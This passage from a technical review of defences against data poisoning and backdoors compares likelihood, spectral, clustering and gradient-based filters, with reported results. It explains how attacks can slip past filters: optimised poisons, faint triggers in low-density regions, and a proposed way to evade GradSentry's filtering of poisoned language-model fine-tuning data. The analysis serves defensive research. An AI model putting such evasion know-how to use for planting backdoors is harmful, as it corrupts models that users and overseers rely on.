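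Bob could also lose the signal by fitting a full covariance to the poisoned data. With 5% poisons and two equally common classes, one in eleven examples with the target label is a poison, so the poisons' centre can appear at most about 3.2 standard deviations from the fitted mean. The trigger doesn't affect the density ratio between the two classes. These poisons therefore score like ordinary mislabelled examples, and the ratio works well if the classes are far apart.

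Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, reach a related conclusion for classifiers in general. Let ρ be the share of poisons in the data and r the density of clean images at some point divided by the density of triggered images there. If clean images at that point almost never belong to the target class, the best possible classifier gives the target class a probability of

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)r)

When 1% of training images are poisoned, triggered images outnumber clean ones at a given point only if their probability density there is more than 99 times that of clean images. A backdoor therefore works best where clean data are sparse. The DSA attack gives each image its own faint trigger, which changes each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, and moves the triggered images towards such regions.

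With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, DSA succeeded 100% of the time. After fine-tuning on a small clean set with a method meant to remove backdoors, it still succeeded 79.4% of the time, while none of the six other attacks exceeded 8.6%. Wang and colleagues put DSA's lead after fine-tuning at 50–85 percentage points, but in their main table it ranges from about 30 points to nearly 100.

The paper also tests four defences that look for poisons or triggers. SampDetox, which cleans the data before training, cut DSA's success on CIFAR-10 to 17.0%, compared with 7.6% for the next most successful attack. None of the other three detected DSA: Neural Cleanse (which tries to reconstruct a trigger), STRIP (which tests how stable predictions are when images are overlaid), and an inspection of the image regions the classifier relies on.

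A likelihood filter should in principle do well against an attack that seeks low density, but Wang and colleagues estimate density over the images themselves, and a low-density image may have ordinary features in Bob's network. If the faint trigger barely changes those features, a poison will still resemble its original class, and Bob may catch it with the density ratio. If the poisons instead form their own cluster, they may distort the density that Bob fits.

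### Limits that apply to every filter

An attacker who knows a fixed filtering rule can choose poisons that pass it. The attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) search for the most damaging poisons that a filter would accept, and they got past several common types of anomaly detector. A high detection rate on older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter would stop an attacker who submits only poisons it would accept.

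The size of the accepted region matters more than the detection rate. With hundreds of features, a likelihood filter can accept most ordinary fish images labelled "dog", so the attacker hardly needs to adapt. Filtering by density ratio restricts where poisons can lie along the line between the classes, but not in other directions.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) identify a more basic limit. Without assumptions about the clean data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. Suppose 500 airplane photographs have a small logo in one corner. An attacker might have added it, or the photographs might all come from an agency that marks its pictures. The two datasets could be identical, so a filter that uses only the data would treat them the same way. The accidental backdoor that Huang and colleagues found in CC3M shows that this can happen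 in practice.

Bob can overcome this limit only with outside knowledge. He could learn how common the logo should be from a trusted set of airplane photographs, and a person can see that a truck labelled "deer" is wrong however many such examples there are. A likelihood filter also assumes that clean features follow the fitted density and poisons do not. Sabolić and colleagues acknowledge that GSSD has no theoretical guarantee and that they cannot say precisely which attacks it will resist.

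### The cost of evading a filter

Defenders can reply that evading the filter also weakens the attack. This reply has good theoretical support when the filter and the classifier use the same fixed features. A triggered image that lies among clean images of its original class has little effect on the classifier, because the clean images outnumber it. If the trigger instead moves images into the middle of the target class, the classifier already assigns them to that class without any poisoning. Such a trigger is dangerous, but removing poisons from the training data wouldn't stop it.

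The argument is less convincing when Bob filters with one network and trains another, because a poison can look typical to the first network while the second learns to recognise its trigger. The argument also concerns backdoors in classifiers with plenty of data, so it doesn't rule out a few poisons that move the decision boundary past one target.

The reply has mixed experimental support. In Sabolić and colleagues' tests at a 1% poisoning rate, Adap-Blend succeeded 64.9% of the time without a defence, compared with 94.5% for the ordinary Blend attack. This suggests that reducing separation lowers the success rate by about 30 percentage points. In Wang and colleagues' tests at the same poisoning rate, the figures were 92.7% and 97.4%, and at a 0.5% rate Adap-Blend did slightly better than Blend. The effect seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the attacks.

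The optimised trigger against GSSD still worked perfectly when no defence was used, so aiming for the target class's mean did not weaken the backdoor. But the trigger had to cover the whole image, and a person might notice it, as they might notice the artefacts in Yaseen and colleagues' poisons. DSA's triggers are far fainter, but the attack is designed to produce poisons in low-density regions, so it doesn't show that a poison can be both faint and typical of its claimed class.

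Fine-tuning on clean data could also make the attack harder if it removed backdoors whose poisons stay close to clean examples. In Wang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning reduced Adap-Blend's success rate from 92.7% to 1.2%. It also reduced the success rate of BadNets, which isn't designed to hide its poisons among clean examples, from 100% to 0%, so the reductions may have little to do with how close the poisons were to clean examples.

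A direct test would give the attacker Bob's features, densities and threshold, let him optimise against all three, and measure his success as Bob tightens the threshold. None of these experiments ran such a test on a likelihood filter.

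## Other filters and other kinds of data

A likelihood filter measures how dense the class given by an example's label is at that example's features. Other filters use the same labelled data but measure something else, so they fail in different circumstances.

| Filter | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Density of the claimed class at the example's features | Poisons have unusual features for their label |
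| Spectral signatures (2018) | Distance from the class mean along the direction in which the class varies most | Poisons cause that variation but are a minority of the class |
| Activation clustering (2018) | Which of two clusters within its class an example falls in | Poisons form the smaller cluster |
| SPECTRE (2021) | Much the same as spectral signatures, after rescaling the features | Enough of the class is clean to estimate its normal spread |
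| EPIC (2022) | How isolated an example's training gradient is | Harmful poisons become isolated during training |
| Characteristic vectors (2024) | Distance to each class's average at many layers of a network | Harmful poisons move towards the target's class at those layers |

### One direction instead of all

Let u_i be the directions along which a class's features vary independently, λ_i the variances along them, and a_i = u_iᵀ(f(x) − μ_y) an example's position along direction i. The directions run from the largest variance to the smallest. With one Gaussian per class,

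log p(f(x)|y) = −½ Σ_i a_i²/λ_i + constant, while the spectral score is a_1²

The likelihood is computed from a sum over every direction of the squared deviation from the mean, divided by the variance in that direction. The spectral score is just the squared deviation in the direction with the largest variance. If that variance, λ_1, is 25, an example 10 units from the mean in that direction gets a spectral score of 100, but the same deviation adds only 4 to the sum in the likelihood.

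Spectral signatures work only if the poisons determine the direction of greatest variance. Suppose a class's clean features have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in all the others. Poisons with the same spread make up a share ε of the class, and their centre lies a distance δ from the clean centre along one of the variance-1 directions. They raise the variance in that direction to 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ², which exceeds 4 only if δ is more than 5.8 at 10% poisons, or more than 17.4 at 1%. If δ is smaller, the score measures variation in the clean features and does not separate out the poisons.

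The filter also works less well as the poisoned fraction of a class, ε, rises towards 50%. If the centres of the poisons and the clean examples are a distance δ apart, their squared distances from the class mean are (1 − ε)²δ² and ε²δ² respectively. At 10% poisons, the first is 81 times the second. At 50% they are equal, so the score doesn't separate the groups.

SPECTRE addresses the first problem by whitening the features, or rescaling them so that normal variation is the same in every direction. It estimates the mean and covariance robustly, so a minority of poisons has little effect. In the example, whitening reduces the variance of 4 to 1. With unlimited data, even a small gap would then give the poisons' direction the largest variance. A training example's squared length after whitening is the distance used in a full-covariance likelihood, but SPECTRE concentrates on directions where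 the variance is still unusually high.

### Two clusters per class

Activation clustering reduces the features of each class to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster mean. The method splits even a clean class in two, so the defender needs a rule for when to treat the smaller cluster as suspicious.

In September 2026, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* compared the two methods on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10. The attack stamped a white 3-by-3-pixel square on images and relabelled them. The clustering rule flagged the smaller cluster if it held at most 35% of the class. Each result in the table is an average over five runs. The backdoor worked in at least 91% of tests at every poisoning rate.

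| Dataset and poisoning rate | Poisons in the target class | Spectral score, area under the ROC curve | Highest possible area | True positive rate of clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| X-rays, 5% | 16.2% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% |
| X-rays, 10% | 28.0% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33.3% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% |
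| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50.0% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0% |

The highest possible area is below 1 because the comparison replaced each spectral score with the image's rank within its class. The most unusual clean image in every other class therefore scored as high as the most obvious poison. The fourth column gives the area that a perfect ranking within the target class would produce. On the X-rays, the spectral score almost reached that area. The score's apparent decline as poisons became more common came mainly from the conversion to ranks.

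Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Half the target class was poisoned in this setting. The 35% rule would have stopped clustering from flagging a cluster that large, and clustering flagged nothing in any class in any of the five runs. It is unknown whether the clusters had separated the poisons. The paper doesn't explain why the spectral score failed, but the equal distances at 50% poisons are a likely reason.

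The paper also tested a stricter rule that flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. In one run on the X-rays, clustering alone found all 235 poisons with no false positives, and the stricter rule found 145. The target class held 1,449 images, so the stricter rule could flag at most about 145.

On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged about 3% of the images with some random seeds and none with others. The paper suggests that some runs may have learned natural subgroups within a class, such as near-duplicates or images of one visual type, which k-means then split off.

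### Distances at many layers

The characteristic-vector defence of De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, is closer to a likelihood filter. It assumes a frozen pretrained network with batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's intermediate outputs. At each of these layers l, the defence records the mean m_l and variance v_l of every channel (one grid of numbers within the layer's output). It computes the same quantities for each class from all the examples with that label, including any poisons. The distance from example x to class k is

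d(x, k) = Σ_l γ_l [β cos(m_l(x), m_l(k)) + (1 − β) cos(v_l(x), v_l(k))]

where cos is the cosine distance, γ_l is the weight of layer l, and β sets the balance between means and variances. The defence discards x if another class is closer than the claimed one. This resembles a density ratio with a threshold of 1, but it uses many layers instead of the last one alone.

De Gaspari and colleagues pretrained four kinds of network on most of CIFAR-10 and then trained a new last layer on 50 other images per class. The attacker altered ship images to make the classifier mistake a chosen frog for a ship. Their tests included gradient matching, which the density-based filters had not faced. The table gives attack success rates for attacks that always worked without a defence:

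| Defence | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 8.4% | 66.1% | 47.7% | 87.4–89.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 2.9% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 64.6–85.1% |
| Characteristic vectors | 2.9% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 89.6% |

Training on clean data alone also gave 89.6% accuracy, so the characteristic-vector filter barely reduced accuracy. De Gaspari and colleagues plotted the gradient-matching poisons that had worked and found that these overlapped almost exactly with real frogs. Poisons that looked like ordinary ships had mostly failed to affect the classifier. This supports the argument that a typical-looking poison has little influence when the defender trains only the last layer.

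The poisons made up 14% of the dataset. With 500 clean images, that means at least 70 poisons. If the attacker added them to the 50 clean ships, they made up at least 58% of the images labelled "ship". This would be a severe problem for spectral signatures, but a comparison between class means can tolerate it. If the poisons lie at the frog mean, a distance δ from the clean ships, and make up a share ε of the images labelled "ship", the ship mean moves a distance εδ towards the frog mean. The boundary halfway between the two class means is then (1 − ε)δ/2 from the poisons. At ε = 0.58, this margin is 0.21δ, compared with 0.5δ when poisons are very rare.

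Like the density ratio, the comparison can miss a distorted poison that resembles no class, because the poison may still be closest to its claimed class. The experiments used only ships and frogs, and the attackers did not try to make their poisons' characteristic vectors look normal.

EPIC drops isolated examples during training. To find them, it periodically selects medoids, which are examples that represent those around them. In the tests with a ResNet-18, EPIC stopped every attack but reduced accuracy from 89.5% to between 70% and 74% at its two gentler settings. At the strictest setting, accuracy fell as low as 16%.

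De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to the small fine-tuning set. EPIC's designers had fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10, where removing some isolated images matters less. A class with only 50 images may also contain many clean images with isolated gradients.

### Network traffic

Most of these defences come from research on images. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues tried three of them on a classifier that detects botnet traffic. The attacker added a trigger to harmless traffic without changing its label, so that malicious traffic with the trigger would later pass as harmless.

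Spectral signatures found an average of 4.8 of 714 poisons after removing 1,000 examples at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 54.4 of 7,152 at 5%. Removing 1,000 examples at random would have found about 5 and 50. SPECTRE did slightly better when it removed 200 or 400 examples, but usually failed to finish when set to remove more. Activation clustering never identified the poisons. The clusters it flagged as suspicious contained 20 to 100 examples, far fewer than the number of poisons.

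Severi and colleagues suggest that small, fully connected networks organise their features differently from image networks. The clean-label attack may be another reason, because the poisons are part of the harmless traffic, which is varied. In either case, a filter that works well on images may not work on tables of traffic statistics.

Their own defence avoids network features. It works as follows:

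1. Train a decision tree and keep the four most important of about 1,100 input features.
2. Cluster the harmless examples by density in those four dimensions.
3. Train a classifier on the largest cluster and the malicious examples.
4. Add the clusters on which this classifier has the lowest loss, retrain it, and repeat until 80% of the clusters are in the training set.
5. Discard the remaining clusters, or replace their most important features with values from the clusters already accepted.

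For a gradient-boosting model, which combines many decision trees, discarding the remaining clusters cut attack success from 79.9% to 0% at 5% poisoning. The defence was less reliable in other tests. With a stealthier trigger that imitated normal traffic, 31–65% of the poisons remained in the accepted clusters. A neural network trained on the filtered data had an F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, of 46–65%, compared with 86–97% for gradient boosting.

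Severi and colleagues also consider an attacker who places poisons in the densest region of the harmless data. They argue that this would be difficult because the attacker must estimate the density and keep the trigger effective, but they did not test it. The same test is missing for likelihood filters.

### Data that the defender cannot see

In federated learning, many clients train one model without pooling their data. Each client trains the current model on its own examples and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages them. A malicious client can poison its own data, and the server cannot run a likelihood filter on those examples because it never receives them.

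The server could look for unusual weight updates instead. However, Takano and Nakamura point out in *Detoxification of Poisoned Recognition Models by Fine-tuning with Out-of-Distribution Samples* that honest clients' updates can also look unusual, because these clients often have different amounts of data and different mixes of classes.

One solution is to move the filter to the clients. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *FL-PBM*, fit a mixture of two Gaussians to each class on each client. A related defence called SCAn, as Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) describe in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, fits two Gaussians to a network's activations. FL-PBM works with the images themselves, so it doesn't need a trained network:

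1. Add a harmless pattern to all the images in a class, which is meant to make irregularities easier to see.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the pixels to the few directions in which the images vary most.
3. Fit the two Gaussians, assign each image to one of them, and treat the larger group as clean.
4. Accept the split only if the groups are well separated, then discard the smaller group.
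5. Remove the harmless pattern, find the pixels that may contain the attacker's trigger, and blur them in the remaining images that are closest to the discarded group.

For step 4, FL-PBM uses the silhouette score. If a is an image's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other group, the score is (b − a)/max(a, b). FL-PBM requires an average score above 0.9. An image scores above 0.9 only if b is more than ten times a. This strict test should protect many clean classes from an arbitrary split, but it may also leave less obvious poisons in place.

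Wehbi and colleagues tested FL-PBM on ten classes from each of two traffic-sign datasets. In every round, 30% of the selected clients were malicious, and these clients poisoned 30–70% of the images in the attacked class. Without a defence, attack success often stayed around 90–100%. After 200 rounds with FL-PBM, it was about 5% or lower. Clean accuracy was above 93% when all clients had the same mix of classes, and about 86–90% when they had different mixes.

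The evaluation doesn't report how many poisons or clean images the filter removed. It also doesn't test filtering without blurring, so the contribution of the Gaussian mixture is unknown. Poisons may sometimes have outnumbered clean images. In the uneven tests, a client could hold 200 images of the attacked class and 100 of the target class. Relabelling 70% of the attacked class would put 140 poisons beside 100 clean images, and the rule in step 3 would keep the poisons.

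FL-PBM also depends on malicious clients running it honestly. To enforce this, Wehbi and colleagues propose running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer where even the computer's owner cannot alter the program. Their trigger was a visible triangle in the corner of the image, which affects the same pixels each time. A feature-collision poison has pixels close to those of an ordinary image of its class, so a mixture fitted to pixels would probably miss it.

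Takano and Nakamura repair the model after training instead. They simulated five clients training on CIFAR-10, one of which carried out a clean-label attack, and the resulting model had 66.48% accuracy. The server then fine-tuned the last layer on 60 labelled images and 9,940 images of unrelated things, mostly with labels that spread the probability almost evenly over the ten classes. The unrelated images tend to lie between the classes, so training on them can correct a boundary that the attack has moved.

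This raised accuracy to at most 78.46%. The 60 labelled images alone raised it to 76.88% and the unrelated images alone to 77.88%, so each set gave most of the improvement by itself. Fine-tuning the whole network worked much worse, reaching at most 70.52%. Takano and Nakamura report neither the attack success rate nor the accuracy of a model trained without poisons, so it is unclear whether the repair stopped the attack or how much of the lost accuracy it recovered.

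### Free text instead of classes

To fit p(f(x)|y), Bob needs many examples with the same label. When a language model is fine-tuned to answer questions, the labels are free-text answers, and most may appear only once in the data. Bob could fit one density to all the examples, but this would no longer test whether an answer suits its question. The model's own probability for an answer given its question is not a substitute, because it corresponds to the posterior p(y|x).

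Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, instead score the gradient that each example would produce in training. They use the gradient of the model's output layer, which turns the features at each position into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). For one example, the gradient is

G = Σ_t (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ

where h_t is the vector of features at position t, p_t lists the predicted probabilities of all possible tokens, and e_t has a 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 elsewhere. The gradient therefore combines the features with the error in the output, so no class label is necessary.

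To save time, GradSentry keeps only an eighth of the rows and columns of G. It then computes the 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in different directions. If q_j is the share of singular value j in their total, the score is

H = −(1/log 16) Σ_j q_j log q_j

A score of 0 means that the whole gradient lies in one direction, and a score of 1 means that it is spread evenly over 16 directions. Zhao and colleagues found that poisons had higher scores. They set the threshold at the lowest point between two peaks in a smoothed density of the scores. If there are no clear peaks, they use 0.7.

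In tests on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, GradSentry removed every poison in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. The poisoning rate was 10%, and none of the fine-tuned models produced the attacker's output. The filter also removed some clean examples, and the number varied by dataset. On WebQA, which has 3,401 examples, the F1 score for detecting one type of poison was 71.5%, which corresponds to about 270 clean examples removed along with 340 poisons. For the same attack on FreebaseQA, the filter removed about two clean examples along with 500 poisons.

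GradSentry also removed every poison at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, while two clustering defences did much worse at the extremes. When the data contained no poisons, GradSentry discarded 10.6% of WebQA but less than 1% of each of the other three datasets. The clustering defences discarded an average of 21% and 27% of the clean data.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the high scores to poisons teaching the model both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the malicious output. A simpler possible explanation is answer length. Each term in the sum for G adds at most one direction, so if training computes the loss only on the answer, as is common, a short answer cannot have a high score. A two-token answer can reach at most log 2/log 16 = 0.25, and an answer needs at least seven tokens to exceed 0.7.

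Every attack in the tests appended the same sentence, which told the reader to click a malicious link. This made the answers longer, so GradSentry may have partly detected their length. An attack that replaced one short answer with another might evade it, but the tests did not include one.

Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the filter. The attacker added bland sentences to the question and put the malicious sentence after part of the correct answer. GradSentry still found every poison. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could choose poisons to lower H, and they leave that test to future work.

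### A fixed number of poisons in a growing dataset

The October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, raises a problem for filters that can only detect poisons when they make up a large enough share of the data. If the number of poisons determines whether an attack works, an attacker can use the same number in a larger dataset, where they make up a smaller share.

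Suppose 250 poisons are enough. The table continues the earlier example, in which clean features had variance 4 in one direction and 1 in the others:

| Examples in the group being filtered | Share of poisons | Gap needed for spectral signatures | Clean examples lost at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 7.9 | 48 |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 25 | 498 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.005% | 245 | about 50,000 |

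Spectral signatures would miss the poisons in the largest group unless those poisons were extremely far from the clean data. Any rule based on finding a second peak in the scores has a similar problem, and so does GSSD's search for a poisoned class.

Mixture models selected with BIC are less sensitive to the poisons' share of the data, because BIC's penalty for an extra component grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. With 512 features and a diagonal covariance, BIC favors a separate component for the 250 poisons if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 17 per poison in the smallest group and 32 in the largest. However, the fitting procedure still has to find a component that accounts for one example in 20,000.

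GradSentry scores each example separately, as does a likelihood filter with a fixed density, so both avoid this problem, but they can remove many clean examples for each poison. GradSentry removed 10.6% of the clean WebQA dataset. At that rate, Bob would lose about 530,000 clean examples from a dataset of five million to remove 250 poisons.
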